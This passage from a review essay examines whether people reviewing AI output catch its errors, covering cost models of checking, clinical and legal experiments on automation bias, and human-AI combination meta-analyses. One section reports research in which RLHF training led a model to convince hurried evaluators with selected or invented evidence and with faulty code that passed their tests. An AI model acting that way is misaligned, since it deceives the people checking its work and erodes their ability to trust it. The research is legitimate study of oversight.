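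The formula also leaves out deterrence and accountability. A vendor may take more care over a product if somebody inspects its output, and a harmed patient has someone to hold accountable. Both are reasons to keep a reviewer who doesn't improve accuracy, but neither helps that reviewer notice the blood thinner. Experiments are needed to measure *d* and *f* for working professionals.

### How long it pays to keep looking

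*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works out when another minute of checking stops being worthwhile. Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters. If the error is there, the reviewer needs *t* minutes on average to find it, and each minute of checking is as likely to reveal it as the last, until it is found. Finding it now saves *s* minutes, which is the time needed to undo the damage later minus the time needed to fix the error now.

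If an error remains, another minute of checking has roughly a 1 in *t* chance of finding it. The extra minute is worthwhile as long as the chance of an undetected error is above *t* ÷ *s*, so the reviewer should stop once the chance falls to that level.

In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to undo if it gets through. The reviewer should stop checking a draft when the chance that it still contains an error falls to 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%. That takes about 12 minutes per draft if the tool gets 10% of its drafts wrong, and less than one minute if it gets 1% wrong. In both cases 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, so the better tool saves time without reducing that share. This remains true until the tool's own error rate drops below 0.85%, when checking is no longer worthwhile. Making errors easier to find, for instance by linking each statement to its source,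 lowers *t* and reduces the errors that get through.

In this model, trusting the tool too much wastes a lot of time. If the reviewer believes the error rate is 1% when it is really 10%, she saves about 12 minutes per draft but lets through ten times as many errors. Once someone has dealt with those errors, each draft has taken 33.5 minutes more than it should have.

Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer of short financial briefs. When its instructions gave the true error rate of 30%, no wrong figure got through. When they gave a rate of 3%, a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. But in a related test, the reviewer almost always checked either every figure or none, although under the formula it should have stopped partway. The reviewer was also given the costs in its instructions, which a busy doctor is not, so the test is weak evidence about people.

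A hospital that wants to drop checking has to know that its tool's error rate is low enough. Lijo calculates that to be 95% confident the rate is under 0.85%, the hospital would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

### Reviewers who don't bear the cost

Lijo's stopping rule counts all the time lost to an error, no matter who loses it, but a reviewer may count only the time she loses herself. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI and not check. The worker's net benefit from checking is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance of catching the error, times the value to the worker of correcting it, minus the effort of checking. As the AI improves, errors become less likely but checking takes the same effort, so a worker may rationally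 stop checking.

Workers switch abruptly between checking and not checking, so two who differ only slightly in how well they spot errors can end up with one checking and the other accepting everything. The employer can be worse off even though the AI gets more tasks right, because a failure may harm the employer much more than the worker. All of this can happen without carelessness or automation bias.

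An employer might respond by paying a bonus for accurate results. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the necessary payment grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. Suppose that checking a draft costs a reviewer $1 worth of effort and catches half of the errors. If 5% of drafts are wrong, checking raises the chance of a correct result by 2.5 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $40 to make checking worthwhile. If 1% are wrong, it has to be at least $200. The same problem affects any rule that pays only for observed accuracy. Paying reviewers to catch errors that the employer has planted avoids it, because the reward then depends on how often the employer plants them.

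Both models describe people who weigh effort against personal gain. Neither includes a doctor's fear of harming a patient, which is also a reason to check. The models are more convincing for people who label data for a living, the case Yin and colleagues mainly had in mind.

### When checking uses up the time saved

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, has figures for both the work and the review. On 220 tasks, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work themselves and 109 minutes to assess a model's version. Suppose the expert accepts a share *w* of the model's drafts and redoes the rest from scratch. The average time with AI is then

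*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the review time and *H* the time the expert needs alone. AI saves time only if *wH* is greater than *M* + *R*. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, so the expert had to accept at least 28% of its drafts to break even.

Patwardhan and colleagues used the share of drafts that graders preferred to the expert's own work as a stand-in for *w*. For GPT-5 that share was 39%, and an expert who reviewed its drafts would have been 1.12 times as fast as one working alone. Without any review, the expert would have been 90 times as fast. For the older GPT-4o the share was 12.5%, and the expert would have finished sooner working without the model.

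These models are long out of date, and experts would presumably accept more drafts from a current one. Lijo points out that even if every draft were acceptable, the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing it, so the work could be at most about 3.6 times as fast. Only quicker review would raise that limit. The calculation understates the benefit of AI by assuming that an expert redoes every rejected draft from scratch, and overstates it by assuming that review catches every error. Patwardhan and colleagues also acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

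In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that the net value of AI to lawyers will often be negligible. Net value here is the time and money AI saves minus what lawyers spend verifying its output. Lawyers can't skip this verification because they have a duty not to mislead the court, and Yuvaraj expects each gain in efficiency to bring a "correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify". Yuvaraj's argument is a hypothesis, and a University of Auckland article, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), presents it as one.

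A legal brief might take a lawyer eight hours, five to find and read the cases and three to write. If an AI tool drafted it in minutes, she might then spend four hours reading the cases it cites, two looking for unfavourable cases it left out, one establishing that two of its citations don't exist, and one rewriting. She would save no time, because checking and rewriting the draft would also take eight hours.

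The best point in Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique from a practitioner's standpoint, is that a lawyer would have to read the cases even if AI hadn't found them. The article argues that lawyers already verify everything, and that Yuvaraj has no timing data to show that cases take longer to verify when AI has found them. In a comment below the article, another lawyer replies that an invented case can take a long time to rule out, a problem that textbooks and case citators don't create. The commenter adds that the reviewer must also look for what the AI left out.

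In the invented brief, those two jobs take three hours, and whether the tool saves time depends mostly on them. A tool that links every citation to a real judgment would remove the hour spent on fictitious cases but not the two hours spent looking for missing ones. Neither side of the argument has measured either job. The paradox is also more plausible for some kinds of work than others. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) describes the work of verification as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work.

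A lawyer who knew where her tool tends to fail could save time by checking only there. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), she usually has no evidence of where it fails, so she must either verify everything or accept a significant risk. Collecting that evidence herself is hardly practical if it takes hundreds of error-free drafts, as in Lijo's example. A vendor or a professional body could collect it for many lawyers at once, but would have to do so again when the model changed.

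### Two costs that move apart

Catalini and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, the falling cost of automating a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge. The cost of verifying the result is

expert's wage × feedback time ÷ expert's experience.

Feedback time is how long it takes for the true outcome to become known. It is milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler catches and years for a venture capital investment. For the blood thinner, it might be the days or weeks until the woman bleeds again. Experience lets an expert foresee the outcome without waiting, but it also raises the expert's wage, so a faster check can still cost more.

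A firm can safely hand a task to AI if automating it costs less than a person's wage and verifying it costs less than the firm is willing to spend on safety. Tasks that meet only the first condition fall into what one paper calls the "Runaway Risk Zone", where using AI is profitable but checking its work costs too much. According to the paper, this zone is likely to grow, partly because automation removes the routine work through which junior staff become experts.

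This conclusion depends heavily on how the model classifies costs. When someone turns a check into an automatic test, the model counts it as execution instead of verification. Verification then includes, by definition, only the checks that nobody has automated, so its continued high cost is to be expected. The paper does acknowledge that better tools for inspecting AI systems would lower that cost.

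Its measurability gap is also easy to misread. The gap is the share of tasks that AI can affordably do minus the share that people can affordably verify. If AI can do 50 tasks out of 100 and people can verify 50, the gap is zero. But if these are two different sets of 50, a firm cannot safely hand over any of the tasks. The paper's "verifiable share", which is the share of tasks that meet both conditions, is more useful.

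Some evidence from software suggests that when work becomes easier to produce, later steps become a bottleneck. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 developers, in which autonomous coding agents raised the number of code changes by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. Review may be one bottleneck, but integration, testing and customer demand also limit releases.

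Bhati proposes tracking the burden of checking with a ratio, the cost of tests, review, security checks and rework divided by the cost of generating the code. The ratio rises when generation gets cheaper, even if checking takes no more work. If checking still costs $50 but the cost of generation falls from $5 to $1, the ratio rises from 10 to 50.

AI also increases the amount there is to check, because it makes text easier to produce. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI. Better screening halves its error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half. A similar increase in workload could cut into the doctor's 12 minutes, which is why some proposals cap reviewers' caseloads. If she has to sign three times as many summaries in the same hours, she can check at most two statements in each, and a summary with two false statements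 out of 40 will pass 90% of the time.

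## Experiments on whether professionals catch errors

Researchers give professionals AI output that contains known errors and count how many remain after review to measure what share the reviewers correct. Few researchers also measure how often reviewers introduce errors into correct statements. Most of the experiments concern medicine, and several used GPT-4o, so they are better evidence about people than about current models.

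### Approving drafts that contain errors

In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care doctors from the area around Baltimore and Washington each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patient messages, which they could edit before "sending". Of these doctors, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance. Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics reports that one had a typo in the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

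In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI drafts containing four errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error. The average doctor missed two thirds of them, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each flawed draft without any edits. For each one, at least a fifth of the doctors edited the text but left the error in, so failing to read the drafts doesn't explain all the missed errors.

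Only five doctors flagged the reply about the child. Its generic advice about stomach viruses might have been good for a child who had one. To see the problem, a doctor had to go back to the original message and make the diagnosis missing from the draft.

The experiment was small, and if 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, the true miss rate among similar doctors could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. It also had no group that wrote replies without AI. Some of these doctors might have missed the ketoacidosis even without an AI draft, in which case the draft did not cause the mistake, although they still failed to correct it in review.

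Junior clinicians did worse in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026. Ashoo reports that they detected 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o while working through simulated encounters, and that 13% of them detected none. They did not detect more when the clinical stakes were higher, so an error like the blood thinner was no more likely to be noticed than one like the wrong chest X-ray date in the invented summary. A low detection rate would be tolerable if busy reviewers saved their attention for serious errors, as people who defend human review often assume, because most of the missed errors would then be minor. Real stakes might sharpen attention in a way that simulated ones don't, and experienced doctors might do better.

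At these rates, a reviewer can make only very few mistakes of her own if she is to improve a draft. If 95% of the draft's statements are correct and she corrects a third of the errors, she improves it only if she makes fewer than about one in 57 of the correct statements wrong. If she corrects 15.8% of the errors, the limit is about one in 120.

### Wrong advice during diagnosis

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) studied doctors who could seek help while making a diagnosis, rather than doctors approving a draft. The 44 participants came from several medical institutions in Pakistan, and all had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult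 or ignore a GPT-4o recommendation for each case, and could also use the usual medical references.

Half of the doctors received GPT-4o's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's registration, as reproduced in the trial database MedPath, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify.

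Three doctors who did not know which group a participant was in then scored the answers. In the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, for their final diagnosis and for sensible next steps. The group given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The final diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the group given unaltered advice and 76.1% of the time in the group given flawed advice.

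The 14-point difference is an average over all six cases, including the three in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors never saw the errors. The effect on a doctor who read a wrong recommendation was therefore probably larger than 14 points.

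The doctors in this trial were susceptible to wrong advice even after 20 hours of AI literacy training. The trial could not show whether, or how much, the training reduced automation bias, because every participant had received it. Ashoo therefore misreads the trial as finding that the training made no difference.

A more serious problem with reading the 14 points as harm is that the comparison group had good advice, and no group worked without advice. The difference therefore combines the damage from bad advice with the loss of help from good advice. If doctors would have scored 80% on their own, bad advice accounts for nearly seven of the 11.6 points between the two raw averages, and the lack of good advice accounts for the other five. If they would have scored 73% on their own, bad advice did no harm.

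Other experiments suggest that most of the 14-point gap came from the harm done by bad advice rather than the absence of good advice. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students to groups, one of which received no AI explanation. Misleading explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant improvement over having none. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, discusses a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases and doctors without it scored 74%. If good advice adds so little, its absence can't account for much of the gap. However, the first study tested students, who are easier to mislead than doctors, and the trial gave doctors access to a chatbot rather than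 a finished recommendation.

### How much experience helps

The older experiments used systems that returned a category or a number. The best known is a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), one of the nine main studies in Sánchez's review. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious each mammogram looked after seeing a suggested rating from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was correct 19.8% of the time, the middle group 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%, so even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time.

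Experience mattered even more in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 radiology residents, half in the early years of training and half in the last two. Each resident read 15 invented breast imaging reports, each with a cancer risk estimate presented as AI-generated, and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening. The estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points in about half of the cases.

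| Residents | Right decision with a sound estimate | Right decision with a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The early-stage residents did especially badly when the report described a cancer and the AI underestimated the risk. Their share of correct decisions fell from 92% to 48%, while the advanced residents' share did not fall.

On a five-point scale, advanced residents' median confidence in the AI was 5 for sound estimates and 1 for wrong ones, compared with 4 and 3 for early-stage residents. The advanced residents could evidently tell which individual estimates to distrust, which is more useful to a reviewer than knowing the system's average accuracy.

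This fits the argument that checking takes roughly as much competence as doing the work. It also makes the mammography result seem less universal. Still, the advanced residents had an easy version of the job, because they read typed descriptions instead of the images themselves, and each report had been edited to agree with its diagnosis. Someone who knows the textbook would easily see that an estimate of 20% contradicts a textbook description of a tumour. With only ten people in each group, the study also can't separate the effect of training from other differences between the groups.

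### When a reliable system starts to fail

A reviewer may have to notice when a tool has become worse, as well as when a particular output is wrong. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with recordings of heartbeats. They call their 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each. The researchers told them the system had been 96% accurate in validation.

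The researchers then made the recommendations increasingly inaccurate. They were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording to give participants a further clue to the errors.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants rejected 58% of those recommendations. Random guessing would have given 50% accuracy, and a participant who realised that the system was always wrong could have scored 100% by answering the opposite.

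Half of the participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. The accuracy of these first answers did not decline significantly over the experiment, so the recordings had not become harder. Their final answers got worse because they abandoned right answers when the system disagreed with them.

This is also one of the few experiments that allow estimates of both detection and false overrides. In the first block, the system was right nine times out of ten, and participants' final accuracy was 81%. They must therefore have rejected about 10% of its correct recommendations if they never caught its one mistake, and about 21% if they always caught it. Both figures are far above 2%, a rate at which a reviewer can still improve a fairly accurate system.

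Few people noticed the decline. Afterwards, six of the 48 said unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, while its accuracy fell from 90% to zero. The group that answered first also became less confident in its unaided answers, even though they were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to blame their own ears when they disagreed with the system.

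The researchers expected that making people commit to an answer first, a form of cognitive forcing, would help, but it didn't. In the last block, participants who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the gap is too uncertain to show that judging first is harmful, but there is no sign of a benefit.

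Other research suggests the opposite. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes experiments in which people, including doctors, deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. Explanations from a language model had a particularly strong effect when they came first. The difference may be due to the kind of evidence available. A doctor who has reached a diagnosis from a case history has reasons to weigh against the model's. Someone who thinks they might hear a heart murmur has little basis for disputing a system that is supposedly right 96% of the time. Many of the heart-sound participants also had modest skills. On average, participants rated their ability with a stethoscope as 3 out of 5, and nearly half had no professional experience.

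The decline was also abrupt and extreme. A real system might get worse by a few points over several months, or only for some patients, which would be harder to notice. But clinicians in practice would find out, at least sometimes, what had been wrong with the patient. Participants in the experiment got no such feedback, so they could recognise the failure only by trusting what they heard.

### Is the problem AI, or wrong information?

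Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object that wrong information from any source would have produced the effect in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. Doctors who receive a mistaken referral letter or a mislabelled scan will presumably do worse too, but that wouldn't show a bias towards letters or scans. To show automation bias, an experiment has to show that people give a machine's error more weight than the same error from another source, which Qazi and colleagues did not test.

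In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether teachers would correct a wrong mark. They sent 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10, with a list showing which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which made the fair mark 8 and the 5 too harsh, while others saw only one, which made the fair mark 2 and the 5 too lenient. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and the other half that an algorithmic grading system had. The teachers then gave their own mark.

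When the mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark if it was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.58 points if it was labelled as the algorithm's. That increase is about 14% in the raw averages, and Goulas and colleagues estimate it at 22% after adjusting for differences between the teachers. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

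The experiment found some automation bias, but it was small and went in only one direction. A teacher who accepted the harsh 5 would have marked three points too low. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the 5 corrected a little over half of that error, and those who thought the algorithm had given it corrected a little under half. Most of the remaining error therefore occurred under both labels. On this evidence, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are largely right, at least about a task in which teachers could work out the correct answer by counting ticks.

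Goulas and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their result. They attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief that the algorithm was competent, but the teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the human colleague's in both versions of the exercise. The teachers also gave those ratings after choosing a mark, when they may have been justifying their choice. The effect appeared among younger, better-educated and more technically confident teachers and not clearly among the others. That would count against the idea that familiarity with technology makes people better reviewers, but the estimates for some of these groups overlap, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution about them.

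Doctors can also make the same mistake as an AI without being influenced by it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A diagnostic assistant built on GPT-4o listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only about half. The assistant made enough errors on these difficult cases, so the researchers planted none.

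When the AI assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. More than two thirds of the apparent deference would therefore have happened without the AI, presumably because the same symptoms misled both the doctor and the AI. The remaining 17 percentage points could be due to the AI's influence, but in a study of this size they could also be due to chance. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant, although the hidden suggestions are a better control than most independent studies have used.

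Experiments that count how often people agree with a wrong AI answer cannot show how much of that agreement is deference without an estimate of how often people would have given the same answer on their own.

| Experiment | What the researchers compared wrong AI advice with | Same error under a human label? |
|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | Correct AI advice | No |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Correct AI advice | No |
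| Schlicker and colleagues | Participants' own first answers, in one group | No |
| Teng and colleagues | Correct explanations, and no explanation | No |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | The same kind of wrong suggestion, hidden | No |
| Goulas and colleagues | The same wrong mark from a colleague | Yes |

Settling the question would require a study that combines these designs. Doctors would be randomly assigned to five groups and work on the same cases. One group would get no advice. Two would get correct advice, labelled as coming from an AI in one group and from a colleague in the other, and two would get wrong advice under the same two labels. Comparing the wrong-advice groups with the no-advice group would measure the harm from wrong advice, and comparing the two wrong-advice groups with each other would show how much of that harm is specific to AI.

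Some groups need to receive correct advice because labeling advice as AI-generated might make doctors accept more of it, whether right or wrong, to the same degree. That would mean only that they trust the AI more than they trust a colleague, which could be sensible if the AI is usually right. If the label made them accept more wrong advice but not more right advice, they would be checking less carefully.

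Goulas and colleagues changed only the supposed author of the error, but real AI errors may also differ from real human errors in ways that make them harder to see. For example, a trainee who doesn't understand a case often writes a hesitant note, while a model may produce a confident one. A full test would therefore also include real errors made by people and by models, and switch the labels on both.

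The dispute changes little about the risk, but it does affect which remedy makes sense. If a doctor continues a blood thinner because a draft discharge summary wrongly included it, the patient may bleed whether or not the doctor would also have believed a colleague's draft. If people defer to AI more than to other sources, it makes sense to teach them to distrust it. But if wrong information misleads them whatever its source, general distrust of AI will mostly make them reject more correct outputs, and it would be better to reduce the errors or make them easier to check.

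Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu propose that people check a system more closely where it performs badly and less closely where it performs well. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later paper from the group behind the original trial, tested a way to encourage this in 72 doctors. The principle is hard to fault, but following it requires knowing how well the system performs. The advanced radiology residents could judge that from each case, but the people listening to heartbeats went on trusting a system that had stopped giving any right answers. Reviewers who can't judge performance themselves depend on a figure from someone else, and an outdated figure, like the 96%, may do more harm than none.

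### Errors that have already got past people

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose errors that a competent person ought to be able to find. The errors left in a real model's output may be of a different kind. Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and training pushes the model towards highly rated ones. This training can reward mistakes that the raters overlook.

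In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues had people judge a model's answers from before and after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with three to ten minutes for each answer. The model answered questions about a long passage in one task and wrote short programs in the other. Training made the model better at convincing evaluators that its answers were right, but it did not make the answers right more often. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and by 18 for the programs.

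The answers also changed in ways that would make an evaluator's job harder. On the reading task, the trained model was more likely to support a wrong conclusion with selected or invented evidence. On the programming task, it wrote faulty programs that passed the tests evaluators thought to try, and its code was harder to read. The training rewarded approval from hurried people, and nobody had intended it to produce a deceptive model.

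The models were small and are now several years old, and the evaluators were paid to rate answers but had no responsibility for using them. Developers have since changed how they train models, for example by rewarding them for writing programs that pass automatic tests. The size of the effect is therefore a poor guide to today's systems. The mechanism is still a reason to think that detection rates for planted errors may overstate how often people catch real ones, because planted errors have not been selected for escaping human notice.

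In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry and colleagues gave 47 people programming tasks that involved security. Those who could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, wrote less secure code than those who couldn't, and they were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Here too, the researchers did not plant the flaws. But the participants were mostly working out a solution with the assistant, and a formal review of finished code might have caught more flaws.

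The closest evidence for law comes from *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), in which Schwarcz and colleagues had law students complete realistic legal tasks with or without AI. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview handed in deeper analysis, but also some hallucinations they had failed to remove. Students who used Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves real sources before it answers, handed in about as many hallucinations as students who used no AI. Since the students were similar in each case, the difference came from what the tools gave them to check. It is therefore hard to assign lawyers, or doctors, a single detection rate.

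### From planted errors to everyday work

Errors are far more common in these experiments than one would hope to find in practice. Four of the 18 patient messages contained a planted error, as did half of the recommendations for one group in the trial by Qazi and colleagues and half of all the recommendations in the heart-sound trial. Researchers have little choice, because if one draft in 50 contained a serious error, 20 doctors reviewing 18 drafts each would see only about seven such errors in total, too few to measure reliably how often doctors catch them.

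The high error rates in these experiments could distort the results in either direction. Professionals may catch a smaller share of errors in practice if their vigilance fades when errors are rare. Participants who find one absurd recommendation may also become suspicious of the rest, and a doctor using a good tool would rarely get that warning. But a high error rate also exaggerates the total harm. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, flawed advice in half of the cases lowered performance by 14 points on average. If one recommendation in 50 were wrong and each did the same damage, the average loss would be about half a point. The benefits of good advice could outweigh a loss that small.

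Some participants surely try less hard on written cases than they would at work, because a mistake can't harm a patient. Others may try harder, because researchers are assessing them and nobody is interrupting. Participants also can't draw on memory of the patient, so detection rates from written cases are most relevant to reviewers who don't know the patient, such as a doctor covering for a colleague.

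One study used real patients and errors that arose in drafting rather than being planted. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes a pilot on 100 general medicine admissions, in which residents edited summaries of the hospital stay drafted by either an AI tool or a doctor. The residents changed a smaller share of the AI-generated text, yet the senior doctors who reviewed the edited summaries found more inaccuracies in those that AI had drafted. This makes it unlikely that the residents edited less because the AI drafts needed less work, although the senior doctors could count only the errors they noticed.

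The choice of tools also limits these findings. The heart-sound, mammography and breast imaging experiments tested reactions to a single label or number, which participants could only accept or reject. A reviewer of a long draft has more ways to fail, since she can correct one sentence and overlook the next, but she also has more material that might reveal an error. The experiments that did use generated text mostly used GPT-4o or older models, and a current model would make fewer of the mistakes that participants missed.

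No one knows whether people would catch a larger or smaller share of the mistakes that remain if models no longer made errors such as misspelling medicines. The remaining mistakes are more likely to be wrong conclusions from accurate facts, like the six-week wait for a blood test. Ashoo observes that there is relatively little direct evidence on whether doctors notice such mistakes, even though a hospital would most want a doctor's judgement on them.

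## Comparisons of people, AI and the two together

To find out whether adding a person improves the result, researchers have to score the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. A detection rate alone doesn't show this. Many studies never score the AI alone, so they can show that the tool helped its user but not whether the user improved on the tool's own output.

### GPT-4 with and without a doctor

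Much of the current argument starts from a trial that Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases, which were based on real patients and had never been publicly released. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the other doctors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own had a median score of 92%. After statistical adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the doctors who used only conventional resources.

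That 16-point lead is imprecise because GPT-4 answered six cases, three times each. The true lead could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

Some doctors may have seen GPT-4's right answers and rejected them, but the main results can't show whether they did. The researchers had refined their own prompt before the test, while the doctors typed whatever they liked. A doctor who asked only about one symptom might never have seen the full answer for which GPT-4 scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting may explain the gap.

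### What happens across hundreds of comparisons

The same pattern appears outside medicine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations, with 0.2 conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

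The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was as accurate at identifying birds as it was at spotting fake reviews. If the person's and the AI's mistakes were unrelated, at least one of them would be right about 95% of the time on the birds and 88% on the reviews. With the AI, people who knew birds achieved most of the possible improvement, while people who could hardly tell a fake review from a real one achieved none. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves and when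 to trust the AI.

About 85% of these results concerned choices from a fixed list, and most of the AI systems were not generative. On tasks in which people created something, the combination of person and AI slightly outperformed whichever of the two did better alone, but the difference could have been due to chance. This gave some hope that combining people with generative AI would work better.

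Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated an earlier meta-analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI alone, so the second figure is based on a small and possibly unusual part of the research. Combinations did better when the person and the AI took different parts of the task, although the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

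AI agents did nearly all the work of that update, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. Its human authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, so people have only partly verified the update.

Both averages also slightly understate the combinations' relative performance, because each combination is compared with the better of two noisy scores, which tends to be inflated by luck.

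### Overriding right answers and accepting wrong ones

A person using AI advice can lose accuracy in two ways, which show up in different comparisons. Overriding correct advice makes the pair less accurate than the AI alone. If she accepts wrong advice, the pair is no less accurate than the AI, but it can be less accurate than she would have been without the AI.

Comparing the accuracy of the AI alone with that of people using it shows only the net effect of their changes. In the hotel review task, accuracy fell from 73% for the AI alone to 69% for people using it, so people introduced four more errors per 100 answers than they corrected. They might have introduced five and corrected one, or introduced 20 and corrected 16. To count each kind of change, researchers have to compare each piece of AI advice with the person's final answer. If they also record the person's answer before the advice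 is shown, they can see whether the advice changed it.

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 68 German medical students to diagnose three written cases with or without GPT-4o. The students with the model first answered unaided, then pasted in the case, read the model's suggestions and answered again. Their final diagnoses were right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the students without the model and 71.6% for the model alone. This is one of the few trials in which people and AI together did better than either alone. The published figures imply the following breakdown of the 102 final answers.

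| Model's top suggestion | Student finally right | Student finally wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right (73) | 65 | 8 |
| Wrong (29) | 14 | 15 |

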